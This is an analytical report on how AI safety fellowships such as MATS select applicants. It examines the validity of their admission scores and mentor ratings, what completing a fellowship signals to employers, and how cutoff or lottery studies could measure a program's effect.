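Streams could see evidence of misuse, so they presumably saw the taste scores too. Mentors may have ranked some of the 47% because they trusted the test, which would create a relationship between scores and rankings even if the test measured nothing useful.

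### The five-hour take-home

In summer 2026, the megastream, which Anthropic and OpenAI ran together, gave applicants a five-hour research engineering exercise that MATS had not designed. MATS reports a correlation of +0.05 between the composite and the scores of the 87 people who completed the exercise, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.26.

MATS calls this its cleanest outside check on the composite, but range restriction makes it a weak one. If the earlier filters had halved the spread of composite scores among the 87, a correlation of 0.30 among all applicants would have fallen to about 0.15, well inside the interval. The result rules out a strong relationship among these finalists but provides little evidence about the full pool.

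Applicants with higher mathematics grades were less likely to score above the median on the take-home, with an AUC of 0.34 and an interval entirely below 0.5. Higher soft skills grades also went with lower take-home scores. With seven measures and so few people, one odd result could arise by chance, but the pattern fits the earlier point that a single composite mixes skills that different jobs need. Mathematics may matter for interpretability but hardly at all for a five-hour engineering task.

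The six people who received offers from the megastream averaged 31.8 points on the take-home, and the 80 it rejected afterward averaged 22.2, so it evidently gave the test serious weight. About 23 of those 80 were still ranked, presumably by other streams with different criteria.

The exercise took 87 applicants five hours each, or 435 hours in total. That is about 72 hours for each of the six offers, compared with at most 12 for the coding screen in winter 2026.

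How much of that time was well spent depends on the test's validity, which nobody has measured. Suppose it was 0.33 among these 87, the average for work samples in ordinary hiring. Picking the best six would then give a gain of about 0.64 standard deviations over the group's average. If the megastream had sent the exercise to a random 40 of them and picked the best six, the gain would have been about 0.51, at 33 hours per offer. Testing all 87 would therefore have added about 0.13 standard deviations while more than doubling the applicants' work. Programs should give long take-homes to few people, or pay them for their time.

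### Predicting mentors' choices is a different task

The composite's AUC of 0.68 measures only how well it predicts which applicants the streams choose. MATS describes this as "real predictive validity", but the streams might be choosing badly.

A rough calculation shows how much could get lost between the two. With streams ranking 18.6% of the people who applied to them, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between the composite and the streams' judgment, if both follow bell curves. Suppose that the streams' judgment predicts performance as well as a typical structured interview, with a validity of 0.42. If the composite picks up only what the streams also notice, its own validity is:

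0.36 × 0.42 = 0.15

The true figure could be higher, because a rubric may capture strengths that mentors overlook. It could also be lower, if the rubric and the mentors both reward something that doesn't help research, such as a famous university or confident writing. Agreement with mentors doesn't show which is the case.

Predicting mentors' choices is still useful for a central filter, which saves everyone time by removing applicants whom no stream would take. The streams' decisions are the right standard for that purpose, but not when MATS wants to know whether a new rubric finds better researchers.

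### How much of a mentor's rating an application explains

Mentor ratings come closer to measuring performance. When MATS tested CodeSignal alongside other parts of the application, its regressions had an R-squared (the share of the variation in ratings that the whole model explains) of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 in the three cohorts. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports these figures beside its conclusion that applications explain "<25%" of the variation, although two of the three are above 25%.

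Small samples inflate all three figures. A model with several predictors always fits some random noise, and the fewer people there are, the more of the variation that fit appears to explain. The expected R-squared from noise alone is the number of predictors divided by one less than the number of people. The adjusted R-squared in the table corrects for this.

| Cohort | Fellows | R-squared | Expected from noise alone | Adjusted R-squared |
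|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The last two columns are calculated with five predictors for winter 2025 and nine afterward, but MATS's description could also mean three and seven. That would make the adjusted values 0.02, 0.26 and 0.15. With either set of counts, "under 25%" is roughly right after the adjustment, which MATS did not make.

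MATS calls the explained share small and selection "fundamentally hard", but R-squared makes useful predictions look weak because it is a squared correlation. An R-squared of 0.25 means a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual ratings, which is higher than any revised estimate in the hiring table. A fairer test is how well the same weights would predict ratings for new applicants. A standard formula puts that correlation at about 0.40 for the summer 2025 model and 0.23 for the winter 2026 model, while the winter 2025 model would be no better than guessing. The two later models probably look better because they include reviewers' scores, which would support having people read applications carefully, but this is still a guess with only three cohorts of about 60 fellows.

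MATS also recommends keeping the reviewers' score for publications, which it calls the most consistent signal across cohorts. But in its more detailed analysis, no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, and the winter 2025 cohort had no publication score.

MATS's data also don't fully support its conclusion that programs can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants near the top is mostly guesswork. Mentors rated only people who got in, so their ratings don't show how the weakest applicants would have done, and an R-squared doesn't show whether prediction works better at the top or at the bottom.

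None of these models used the 2026 composite, because mentors had not yet rated the summer fellows when MATS wrote its analysis. Those fellows have since finished the program, so MATS can now compare their composite and taste test scores with their mentors' ratings. With 100 Empirical fellows, MATS would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28.

### What mentors' ratings measure

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyzed the four ratings that mentors give each fellow. In each of four cohorts, a single factor explained between 60% and 69% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 25% if the ratings had been unrelated. These figures imply that the average correlation between pairs of ratings was about 0.47 to 0.59.

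MATS attributes the correlation between mentors' ratings in the four areas to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating. A mentor impressed by a fellow's experiments may also rate the fellow's knowledge of AI safety highly without having seen much of it. But the ratings would also correlate if good researchers tend to be strong in all four areas. MATS could separate the two explanations by having someone other than the mentor rate some of the areas.

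Averaging four measurements cancels out much of their error if they are independent, but little if they all reflect one impression. For ordinary hiring, Sackett and colleagues assume that supervisors' ratings of overall performance have a reliability of 0.60. If mentors are about as reliable, even a perfect measure of ability could explain only 60% of the variation in their ratings. The 23% explained for summer 2025 would then be more than a third of that maximum.

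Even a reliable rating can leave out something important. Sackett, Berry and colleagues acknowledged in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023) that supervisors' ratings may be an incomplete measure of performance. Most of what psychologists know about hiring tests depends on those ratings. In fellowships, the mentor who rates a fellow usually chose that fellow, and may see what they hoped to see or reward the qualities they selected for. MATS warns that its reviews of fellows' research plans correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings, and that the correlation is weaker in later cohorts.

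Publications are a measure of fellows' success that doesn't depend on the mentor's impression. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow had published at least one paper. However, MATS fitted and tested each model on the same people, in groups of only 42, 26, 21 and 87 fellows. With several predictors and 21 people, noise alone could easily produce an AUC that high. A fellow's publication record before the program was the strongest predictor in the two cohorts that had a score for it. This may reflect skill, but people who arrive with papers may also have coauthors and half-finished projects that lead to more papers.

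### How often experts agree about research ideas

If mentors' judgment is the standard, it matters whether two good mentors would judge the same work alike. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten AI safety researchers, recruited through MATS and Constellation, scored 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others.

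Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterward. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Agreement on these comparatively easy cases was about 77%.

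Transcripts of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they expected different results from an experiment, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. But some disagreements came from avoidable errors, with 17% due to one person misreading the proposal and 9% due to not knowing about earlier work.

An agreement rate of 53% does not mean that the researchers had no judgment. Suppose that one proposal really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

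Agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 53% then implies that each researcher is right about 62% of the time. A majority of three such researchers would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of nine about 78%. Several quick, independent opinions would therefore help a program choose between similar candidates.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Mentors often have even less time per applicant. In MATS's data, Lee Sharkey's stream had 396 applicants, and spending ten minutes on each would have taken 66 hours.

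Applicants probably differ more than these proposals did, since one model wrote all the proposals and the researchers saw only those that had passed several rounds of filtering. Mentors will probably agree more often than the researchers did about who is strong, but find it about as hard to choose between applicants just above and just below the cutoff.

Language models did worse than the researchers. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices in 60% of the 92 comparisons, and most other models were close to chance. The models' choices changed with the order of the proposals. They also gave too much credit for answering the question that had prompted a proposal, which could be a problem in admissions if a grader rewards applicants for neatly answering the question on the form. When Fable 5 scored one proposal at a time, which is closer to how MATS used its grader,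 it reached 58% at best. MATS's grader also used publications and work experience, which are easier to grade than an idea.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste by results instead of agreement with experts. A person or model proposed experiments on an AI research problem, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the score depended on the quality of the final solution and the computing used. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing. Weak agreement with experts' preferences therefore doesn't imply poor judgment about experiments.

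The two kinds of judgment may also differ because choosing a concrete plan is harder than choosing a general direction. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the papers that researchers published the following year. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete plans, and expert reviewers rated the models' ideas furthest below the researchers' on their chances of success. If the same is true of people, a test that asks applicants to assess a research direction, as MATS's did, doesn't measure the harder skill of choosing a concrete plan.

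A fellowship could borrow the design of TasteVal and have applicants direct experiments while an AI agent does the programming. Slow coders would no longer be at a disadvantage, and applicants could be scored on their results, so graders wouldn't have to agree about taste. The full version allows 40 hours on a high-end AI chip per attempt, so applicants would need much smaller problems. They would also need supervision, because they could ask Opus 5.5 for experiment ideas and get better ones than most experts would suggest.

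## What completing a fellowship tells an employer

Like fellowships, employers hiring junior researchers can learn only so much from a CV and a few tests about how someone will do research. A former fellow, though, has already spent months working under an experienced researcher. An employer might infer that the program taught the person useful skills, that it chose them over many other applicants, and that they cared enough about AI safety to give up time and perhaps pay.

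An employer filling one job hardly cares whether a fellow learned to do research during the program or could do it already. But it matters a great deal to rejected applicants. They lack something former fellows have if fellowships mainly teach, but if fellowships mainly select, many of them could do the job just as well, and an employer who ignores them misses good candidates.

### Signaling and filtering

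In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how education could raise people's pay even if it taught them nothing. Employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can observe education, which takes time, money and effort. Education works as a signal only if productive people can get it with less time, money or effort than others. Otherwise, everyone would respond to the same pay offers by getting the same amount of education, and employers would learn nothing from it.

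In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off skipping it and earning 1. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he gets the education. Only the more productive workers then have the education, which confirms the employer's belief that it indicates productivity.

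Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the groups, so 1.1 units of education would work as well as 1.9. Without any signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with here. More generally, Autor (2016) writes in his MIT lecture notes that people may gain from conveying information that costs society more than it is worth. But Spence's example leaves out one benefit of signaling, because its workers produce the same amount whether or not the employer can tell them apart. A research team that hires the wrong person loses supervision time as well as salary.

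Fellowships also differ from education in Spence's model because spending the time and money isn't enough to get one. Kenneth Arrow's 1973 paper "Higher Education as a Filter" is a closer match. It treats college as a device that sorts people by ability without making them more productive (quoted at length in Econlib's *What Arrow Said*, 2012). Arrow thought that professional schools and science courses clearly taught useful skills, but he left this out of the model to see what would follow from sorting alone. In that model, spending more on college would not raise output in the rest of the economy. Likewise, if a fellowship only filtered people, adding places would change who gets hired but would not create more capable researchers.

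### Skill, selection and commitment

MATS's 2026 job advertisement *Program Systems Associate* describes the organization's mission as solving the talent shortage "through training, credentials, and community". Selection seems to account for much of fellows' ability when they finish. In 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues conducted 31 interviews for MATS. They wrote that people usually need years to become useful in the field, while the main program lasts ten weeks, so MATS finds it more reliable to admit people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

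According to MATS, fellows in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated their improvement at an average of 1.5 points out of 10 for depth of technical skill and 1.9 for breadth of knowledge. These self-ratings have no comparison group, and most people would have learned something in those weeks anyway. Mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, so by their judgment, a lab that treated the fellowship as sufficient proof of ability would have been wrong about most of these fellows.

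In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. They mentioned increased skill 32 times, a stronger resume 30, professional connections 24, a reference from a mentor 21, and individual support from staff 13. Skill was the most common answer, although MATS wrote in its summary that connections and resumes dominated the list and that skill was named less often. The summary is loosely right in that resumes and references, which both help by convincing other people, had 51 mentions together. Only 123 people responded, roughly a quarter of all alumni, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part.

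Commitment is harder to infer. By Spence's reasoning, completing a fellowship shows commitment only if it is a smaller sacrifice for people who care about AI risk than for people who don't. For most fellows, the main sacrifice is the pay they give up, which depends on their other options. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company's safety team might earn around $350,000 a year. Someone who left a job at that salary for Anthropic's four-month fellowship would earn about $50,000 less over those months, while most students would earn far more from the fellowship than from a summer job. Anyone who wants the $350,000 job also has good reason to do the fellowship, whether or not they worry about AI. Finishing an unpaid program such as SPAR is better evidence of motivation, at least among people who have the time to do one.

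### How employers use fellowships

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Like Kidd, he found that organizations with money to hire often lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they tend to take only people who need little help. (A few larger organizations had enough supervisors but could not get approval for more staff.)

These organizations can tolerate few hiring mistakes. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgment they know. They consider this much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Teichman concluded that fellowships matter in hiring because they give people in the field a long time to observe a candidate.

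MATS had some stake in that conclusion, and it chose which organizations to interview. But the interviewees also criticized fellowships, saying that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Organizations short of supervisors need to make exactly that distinction. AI may make this problem worse. Interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with judgment about what to work on.

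Interviewees also wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. They found ordinary academic references of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Mentors might exaggerate too once they know that employers will read their evaluations, so employers would need to see how each mentor had rated earlier fellows. Employers might also learn little more from several ratings than from one, since the ratings that MATS mentors already give in four categories mostly rise and fall together.

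Other surveys of employers mention fellowships, though mainly as training. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organizations suggested ways to build skills. The programs with several mentions were, in order, BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship, MATS, and fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA and Pivotal. BlueDot's introductory courses are much easier to get into than MATS, so these leaders were evidently not just naming the most selective programs. BlueDot also spoke to more than ten hiring managers and reported in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that they wanted people who could work independently from the start and had a strong track record, from either years of experience or a few impressive projects.

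AI safety employers advertise for skills, experience and publications that a fellowship can help someone acquire. Anthropic wants safety researchers with substantial engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work. According to a 2025 advertisement for its London team, JobLeads' *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science (London)*, candidates don't need formal certifications or educational credentials. In its *Research Engineer* advertisement, the Center for AI Safety looks for a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute asks for research code, well-argued proposals and good research taste in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency* advertisement. A fellowship that led to a conference paper would help with all of these jobs, but the program's name alone would not meet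 the requirements. Kidd called MATS "a great thing on your resume" but said that it would often not be enough without a good piece of finished work.

A fellowship is also more useful for some jobs than for others. Teichman found that AI companies fill many of the roles that put safety research into production with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Three months of independent research gives an employer little evidence of whether someone can work in a huge shared codebase.

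### What the placement figures count

Fellowships advertise that an impressive share of their alumni go on to work in AI safety, but their figures cover different groups of people.

| Program | Date of figure | Reported result | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Autumn 2025 | 80% work on AI safety or security | Alumni who graduated before 2025 |
| MATS | Winter 2025–26 | About 80% work directly in AI safety or security | "Alumni", with no date limit |
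| MATS | January 2026 | 80% have permanent jobs in AI safety | All 446 fellows |
| MATS | August 2026 | 80% still work in AI alignment | Fellows from before 2025 |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | 40% joined Anthropic full time | First cohort |
| Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full time | Past cohorts |
| Astra | 2026 | Over 80% work full time in AI safety | First cohort |

MATS's 80% figure originally covered only people who had finished before 2025, according to its call for the winter 2026 cohort. Its next call dropped the date limit. In his January interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd applied the figure to all 446 fellows, which would make about 357 people. But roughly 180 of those fellows were in the two 2025 cohorts. Excluding them leaves about 265, and 80% of that is around 210. Kidd also said that some of the people he counted as having permanent jobs were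 independent researchers living on grants. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026) restored the date limit, and this narrower version is the better one to use.

The alumni survey doesn't resolve this question. Its table implies that 86 of the 106 people analyzed worked at leading AI companies, including all 18 in the most recent group. MATS sent the survey in the same quarter that its summer 2025 program ended, so the table probably contains a coding error.

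Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reported Anthropic's 40% hiring figure in December 2025. Anthropic had planned to take 10 to 15 people in that cohort, so 40% means about four to six hires. With so few people, the figure is imprecise: five hires out of 12 would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 19% to 68%. Anthropic's later figure is more informative because the program has now had more than 200 participants, though some may not have finished yet. Anthropic evidently kept hiring a large share of its fellows as the program grew.

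None of these figures shows how many fellows would have found such jobs anyway. Estimating that would require comparing fellows with similar people who were not admitted.

### What an employer can infer from a fellowship

Suppose that 10% of the candidates for research jobs are capable, and that a fellowship admits 30% of the capable ones and 3% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are capable, and 30 of them become fellows. So do 27 of the other 900. The probability that a former fellow is capable is therefore:

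30 / (30 + 27) = 53%

Only 70 of the 943 candidates without a fellowship, or 7%, are capable. A former fellow is about seven times as likely to be capable. Yet those 70 make up 70% of all capable candidates, and an employer who requires a fellowship will never consider them.

Having a fellowship is much stronger evidence than lacking one. It multiplies the odds that someone is capable (the chance that they are, divided by the chance that they aren't) by 0.30 / 0.03, or 10. Lacking one multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.97, or 0.72. An employer should therefore take a former fellow seriously but count the lack of a fellowship only slightly against a candidate.

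In this example, the fellowship admits 5.7% of all candidates, the same share as MATS did in summer 2026. But the example assumes more accurate selection than existing evidence supports. If ability and admission scores follow bell curves, admitting 30% of capable candidates and 3% of the others requires a predictive validity of about 0.67, while the best single method in Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates had a validity of 0.42.

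| Validity of admission | Share of capable candidates admitted | Share of others admitted | Chance that a former fellow is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 4.8% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4.0% | 37% |
| 0.67 | 30% | 3.0% | 53% |

At a validity of 0.3, three quarters of former fellows would fall short, and 86% of the capable candidates would have no fellowship. This fits Kidd's comment, made when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, that many of those it rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers", some of whom had already done AI safety research.

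Training makes a former fellow more likely to be capable. If the program in the first example taught a third of its 27 weaker fellows enough to make them capable, the chance would rise from 53% to 68%. A second filter also helps, but not much if most people pass it. In summer 2025, 75 of 98 MATS fellows continued into the extension. Even if all 23 who left were weak, a 53% chance would rise to only 69% for those who stayed, and some of the 23 may have left for jobs.

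All of this assumes the employer knows nothing else about the candidate. An employer who has already read the candidate's papers and checked their degree should give the fellowship less weight if the program selected on the same things. A candid account from the mentor is more useful because it adds something the employer couldn't have seen.

Spence noted that an employer's beliefs about people who never apply can survive because the employer gets no evidence against them. A team that requires a fellowship may be happy with everyone it hires and never learn how well other people would have done. It could find out by regularly interviewing a few strong candidates who haven't done a fellowship.

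### Work trials and credentials

For the organization that hosts a fellow, the program is a long work trial. Anthropic's researchers mentor its fellows for four months, and by the end Anthropic can judge the fellows' work directly instead of relying on what its admissions process predicted. Other employers see the fellowship as a credential, unless they know the mentor.

The host's hiring decisions can make the credential weaker evidence of ability for other employers. Suppose that 53 of 100 fellows are capable and the host hires 35, including 32 of the capable ones. Only 21 of the remaining 65, or 32%, are capable, so an outside employer who assumed 53% would be too optimistic. In practice, many fellows have good reasons to go elsewhere, and Anthropic says it has supported many more of them into full-time safety work at other organizations. An employer can ask the mentor whether the host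 wanted to keep the fellow. Not getting a job with a MATS mentor is weaker evidence against a fellow, since MATS draws mentors from dozens of organizations and many have no job to offer.

Some of Teichman's interviewees wanted trials of about four weeks, used only for hiring, so that they could assess four to five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks. The rest of the increase would require supervisors to take on more people at once, and these organizations are short of supervisors.

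Even trying out three times as many candidates could be worthwhile. Suppose a team wants one hire and can supervise five people at a time. If observed work has a validity of 0.5, as assumed earlier, picking the best of five after three months gives an expected gain of 0.58 standard deviations over the average candidate. The team would do better by picking the best of 15 after three four-week rounds of five, as long as the short trials had a validity above about one third. But candidates would have less time to learn and would probably produce little research, and the 14 who weren't hired might have left jobs to take part.

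### How much work the credential saves

The strongest argument for relying on fellowships is that senior researchers have little time to assess candidates. Suppose a senior researcher needs 40 hours to find out for certain whether someone is capable. In the original example, an employer would have to try out 1.9 former fellows on average to find one capable person, which would take 76 hours. With other candidates, it would need 13.5 trials and 539 hours.

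A work test that is quick to mark narrows that gap considerably. Suppose a test takes half an hour to mark, and 70% of capable candidates pass, along with 10% of the rest. If the employer gives it to everyone and tries out only those who pass, finding a capable person takes about 47 hours among former fellows and 121 among the others. The saving from recruiting former fellows falls from 463 hours to about 75. Fellowships therefore save the most time for employers who have no good test of their own.

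Fellowships and their funders pay for that saving. Kidd's estimate of $40,800 for each additional MATS fellow comes to about $77,500 per capable fellow if 53% are capable. At $200 an hour, 75 hours of a senior researcher's time is worth only $15,000. An employer that gets the information for free should use it, but screening alone would be a poor reason to fund a fellowship. Most of the return has to come from the research fellows do and what they learn.

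Employers can keep most of the saving without requiring a fellowship. They can read former fellows' applications first, then use a work test to decide which other applications to review closely. In the example, only 30 of the 57 former fellows are capable, so if the field's employers wanted to hire 50 capable people, they would have to find at least 20 elsewhere.

### Whether earlier programs help people get into MATS

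Fellowships also select people, so one program can act as a credential for the next. In his January interview, Kidd encouraged applicants to try other programs, including Pivotal, ERA and SPAR, and said relevant research experience would strengthen their CVs. He also said people who come to MATS with research experience do much better on average. An earlier program might help someone get in either because reviewers recognize its name or because it taught the person something useful.

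MATS's data are a poor test of either explanation. Applicants for summer 2026 ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programs, and the number of kinds they ticked barely predicted a ranking (AUC 0.53). Among the 791 Empirical applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.52, which could be due to chance.

But the count treats all programs alike. Someone who had completed a competitive full-time fellowship would tick one box, while someone who had taken an introductory course and joined a local group might tick two. A particular credential could therefore be valuable even if the AUC is low. If 5% of applicants had completed a particular fellowship and this doubled their chance of a ranking, the AUC for having completed it would still be only about 0.525, because so few applicants had done so.

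MATS also asked which programs applicants had attended, but a bug in the form swapped the follow-up questions. Applicants who ticked "research program" were asked about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" were asked about research programs. The answers are reliable only for people who ticked both. MATS could compare the programs within that group, although its members may not be typical applicants.

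Years of involvement predicted rankings somewhat better, though the AUC fell from 0.60 among all applicants to 0.57 among Empirical applicants who had reached the streams. More years could mean more skill, more contacts or a longer list of programs, so this result doesn't show whether reviewers favor familiar names.

MATS uses a language model to grade applications, so it could test directly whether naming an earlier fellowship changes an applicant's grade. The model could grade each application twice, once as submitted and once with the names of earlier fellowships removed but the research done there left in. Any difference in the grades would come from the names. MATS could then run the same test with its mentors on a sample of applications, giving each mentor only one version of any application.

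## Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed

Hiding the names of applicants' earlier fellowships would show how much reviewers favor those fellowships, but not whether a fellowship changes what people go on to do. Placement rates can't show that either, because fellowships choose people who were already likely to do well. Suppose 80% of a program's alumni work in AI safety. The program added 10 percentage points if 70% of all alumni would have done so anyway, but 50 points if only 30% would have.

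Alumni surveys give only weak evidence of a program's effect. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Someone who thought MATS made a slight difference could honestly answer "possibly", and fewer than half of alumni replied. MATS also reported that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have looked for another way into the field. MATS warns that the benefits alumni credit to the program in its 2025 survey are "not a controlled estimate".

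### Seventeen programs and no comparison group

In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety searched the public documents of 17 programs, including MATS, Astra, SPAR, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship, for evidence of what they add. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their main figures, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. These programs score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so the specialist argued that each could already use its rejected applicants as a comparison group but never has.

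Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one, but thought it would need people with expertise in AI safety strategy, who are hard to hire. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Applicants and other funders therefore can't check whether those investigations were sound. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. As of early December 2026, no AI safety program appears to have published a near-miss study.

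### How a cutoff study works

The specialist proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Application scores are noisy, so two people a point apart are probably about equally good, and luck largely decides which of them gets in. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, the average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The two who turned out strongest had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

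A program could do the study with its existing records:

1. Publish the outcome and the method of analysis before anyone looks at the data. The specialist suggested full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, and publications as a second.
2. Use the old scores to find the people nearest the cutoff on each side.
3. Look up what all of them are doing, using LinkedIn and published papers, so that nobody has to answer a survey.
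4. Have someone who doesn't know who was admitted decide which jobs count as AI safety work.
5. Estimate how much the outcome jumps at the cutoff.

One commenter pointed out that without the first step, a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the result. The fourth step is harder than it sounds because former fellows usually list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so someone else would have to remove it from the profiles first. Applicants also gave their data for an admissions decision, so a program would need their consent or another legal basis to reuse it. The specialist suggested adding a consent checkbox to future application forms.

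At MATS, each stream ranks its own applicants, so there is no single cutoff for admission. The closest substitute is the threshold on the composite score that helped decide who reached the streams in summer 2026, but too few applicants just above it were admitted for a useful comparison. Of the 260 lowest-scoring Empirical applicants who passed the threshold, streams ranked 22 and made offers to perhaps 15, or 6% of the 260. If the fellowship raised a person's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, applicants just above the threshold would work in it only about one percentage point more often than those just below. MATS would do better to compare the last person each stream accepted with the first person it left on the waitlist.

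### What one cohort could show

Suppose that 80% of the 126 people who received offers from MATS in summer 2026 later work in AI safety, along with 60% of the 63 it waitlisted. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 126 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 63) = 0.071

The 20-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it. But the 95% interval runs from 6 to 34 points, so the benefit could be modest or very large. If the figures were 80% and 70%, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, and MATS would probably fail to detect it.

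| People compared | True gap | Standard error | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 offered, 63 waitlisted | 20 points | 7.1 points | 80% |
| 126 offered, 63 waitlisted | 10 points | 6.8 points | 31% |
| Closest 30 on each side | 20 points | 11.5 points | 41% |
| Four such cohorts, 504 and 252 | 10 points | 3.4 points | 84% |

If a program found a 10-point gap in one cohort, the interval would run from −3 to 23 points. The data would fit anything from slight harm to a large benefit, so the program should not conclude that it makes no difference.

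Many of the 126 were mentors' first choices, so the full comparison also isn't a true near-miss study. If the fellowship had no effect, and admissions scores followed a bell curve and predicted who stays in the field with a validity of 0.3, about 66% of the people offered a place would work in it, compared with 60% of the waitlisted. With a validity of 0.5, the figure would be 71%. Selection alone could account for 6 to 11 percentage points of a 20-point gap. Comparing only the 30 people closest to the cutoff on each side removes most of this bias, but leaves too few people for a precise answer.

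Several programs could pool their data, and the applicant database that Kairos is building would make that easier. The pooled result would be more precise, but it couldn't show which programs work.

Some waitlisted people also get in later, when others turn down their offers or when they reapply. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Dropping the near misses who later became fellows would be a mistake, because those who kept trying were probably among the most committed. Researchers normally keep everyone in their original group and adjust the result. If everyone offered a place took it, and a quarter of the waitlist became fellows later, a 20-point gap between the groups would imply that the effect of the fellowship was about 20 / 0.75, or 27 points.

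Applicants who narrowly miss can also join a different fellowship. The study would then measure what MATS adds over an applicant's next best option, which is useful to someone choosing between programs. A funder deciding whether fellowships are worthwhile at all would need to know what happens to people who get into none.

### The dispute over a lottery

A commenter with a background in global health proposed a stronger test, in which MATS would fill one round by lottery among its best applicants. Random selection would make the lottery's winners and losers alike on average, so researchers wouldn't have to assume that scores near the cutoff are mostly noise.

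Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, had three objections. Because he expects very powerful AI within years, he worried that weaker fellows would waste top mentors' time when it matters most. Mentors might also refuse a random draw. Finally, the results he cares about most, such as new organizations and leading roles, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program.

The first objection looks weak if the lottery includes only people whom streams have already ranked. Under the earlier formula with a validity of 0.3, drawing 126 fellows at random from all 189 ranked applicants would lower their average expected performance by only about 0.05 standard deviations. MATS could reduce that loss by letting each stream keep its first choices and draw lots only for its last place. The objection about mentors is more serious. Mentors presumably found all 189 people acceptable, since they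 ranked them, but they are volunteers and may still insist on their first choice. MATS would have to run the lottery with mentors who agreed to it.

The specialist replied that Kidd's urgency is a reason to do the retrospective study, which needs no lottery, mentor consent or change to any cohort. The study also avoids the delay, because MATS made its admissions decisions for summer 2025 and earlier cohorts at least 18 months ago. Kidd then made the best case he could for randomized trials at MATS. He suggested that MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could improve quickly and cheaply, or that a panel of experts could judge fellows' research at the end of the program instead of waiting for their careers to develop.

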